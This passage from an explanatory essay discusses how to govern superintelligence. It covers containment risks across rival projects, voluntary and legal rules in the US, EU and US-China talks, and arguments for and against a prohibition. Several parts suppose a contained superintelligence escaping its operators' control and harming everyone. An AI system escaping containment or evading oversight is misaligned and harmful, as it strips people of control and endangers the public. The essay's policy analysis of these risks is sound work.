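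The operators could also publish who may submit questions, the subject of each question, who received the answer and every failure. Some answers would have to stay secret, such as the design of a pathogen that the system described so doctors could prepare for it. The public would have to rely on delegates with security clearance to review these answers, as it does with intelligence services. Such delegates can be too trusting and often see only what the service chooses to show them. The redactions METR encountered at Anthropic suggest that even welcome inspectors would face the same problem.

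### The least careful project

Even an accountable and secure project can't protect people from a careless rival. If a single containment failure could harm people everywhere, every project able to build a superintelligence has to contain it.

Suppose there are ten such projects. Nine have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic failure each year, and the tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10.8%. Making the nine careful projects perfect would lower it only to 10%, while bringing the tenth up to their level would lower it to about 1%. Spending money on improving the best container would therefore do little for the public compared with a common minimum standard.

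The number of capable projects may also grow quickly. Open-weight models are the hardest to control because anyone can download them and run them with no boundary. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best published models. If Kokotajlo's guess about secrecy is right, they would be closer to six to twelve months behind the leading companies' internal models.

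Benchmark scores may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models, and developers might stop releasing weights if their models became dangerous enough. If neither is the case, a careful developer that spent two years testing its container might finish after others had released an equally capable open-weight model. Making its own system safe would then not make the world much safer.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 for a similar reason. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

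That argument is reasonable for one company, but every company can use it, and if they all do, none of them pauses. Anthropic did later delay some training voluntarily, so the change didn't rule out pausing. But its original pledge, made in September 2023, lasted less than two and a half years, and the operators of a contained superintelligence might have to keep their promises for decades. Only a rule that also binds competitors would remove the reason to break those promises.

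### What binds developers in December 2026

Few existing rules do that. In the United States, the main agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Despite its title, the accord is about today's frontier models, since a presidential order of the same day tells officials to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence".

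Each company promises internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary and reports that the president described it as corporate "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. A company can therefore choose who examines it and much of how it is tested.

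The signatories met officials again on 3 December and, the Jerusalem Post reports, agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make failures to comply easier to see, but the accord carries no legal penalty for them. It also leaves each company free to decide what its systems work on and who benefits.

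Illinois has gone further by legally requiring audits of frontier developers. This requirement is more valuable than a similar promise in the accord because a developer can't drop a legal duty when a competitor gets ahead. But auditors can only report on how a company is run, not make its decisions.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that the provider restrict or withdraw a model. But the rules mostly concern models on the European market. A developer that kept a superintelligence in a sealed building and sold only its discoveries might be able to argue that it had never put the model on the market. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military,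 defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover many national projects.

The agreements between the United States and China are looser still. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which would meet by November. The channel could matter a great deal if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid and the first country's government had to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

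Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

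A human commander can satisfy that agreement by approving whatever a machine recommends. The agreement also doesn't limit what either country builds, and in the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. So at the end of 2026, no rule requires every project able to build a superintelligence to contain it.

### The case for prohibition

Many critics conclude that nobody should build one yet. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

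The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and however good their intentions. If so, it hardly matters who directs it at first, because they would soon lose control. MIRI's governance researchers have drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train a model, track advanced chips and restrict research that could make dangerous training cheaper.

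A person can support a prohibition without being as pessimistic as MIRI. A failure could be irreversible and would harm people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody has yet shown that a superintelligence would be adequately contained. The weakest-project problem is also a practical reason for a prohibition, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity but would find it much harder to judge whether twenty secretive projects had all contained their systems well. A rule against very large training runs may therefore be easier to verify than a rule requiring good containment from every project.

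In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist and create a new cabinet-level agency, Common Dreams reports. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the same month. Neither has become law, and the American bill has poor prospects under President Trump, who said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA.

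### Enforcement, rivals and lost benefits

Opponents of a ban argue that nobody could enforce it. A law against superintelligence would need a test for it, and a regulator who waited for a system to pass that test would act too late. Regulators would have to limit something they could measure in advance, such as computing power. That works while frontier training requires huge numbers of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, but it would become less effective as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years and be far easier to hide.

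This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. But policing research means watching what scientists write and discuss, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips and could itself concentrate power in whoever did the watching. OpenAI's leaders similarly warned that a ban would need something like global surveillance. A ban on large training runs seems enforceable for some years, and its supporters would have to make good use of that time.

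A more common objection is that rival states would cheat or refuse to join. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Supporters of a ban answer that China also fears losing control. Will Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, wants American companies to stop training new frontier models while the government negotiates a deal with China.

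Whether a deal would last depends partly on what each government believes about containment. If both thought that a superintelligence would escape from anyone who built it, neither would expect to gain by cheating, and self-interest could be enough to sustain a ban. If either came to believe that it could contain one, it would expect to gain enormously by cheating. Progress on containment could therefore make a ban harder to maintain, even as it made a superintelligence safer to build. Governments would have to agree on shared control before such progress led one of them to believe that it could win alone.

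A ban would also delay any benefits that only a superintelligence could provide, and people would die waiting for its cures. Supporters of a ban can reply that weaker AI would remain legal and might find many of the same cures, though perhaps not for the hardest diseases.

The prohibition in the Statement is supposed to end, but the Statement doesn't say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or how to measure public support. A few determined sceptics might keep the ban in place forever, or a government eager to start development might declare both conditions met. The Statement's supporters could reduce both risks by specifying in advance what evidence would be enough and giving the decision to a body that neither the developers nor any single government controls.
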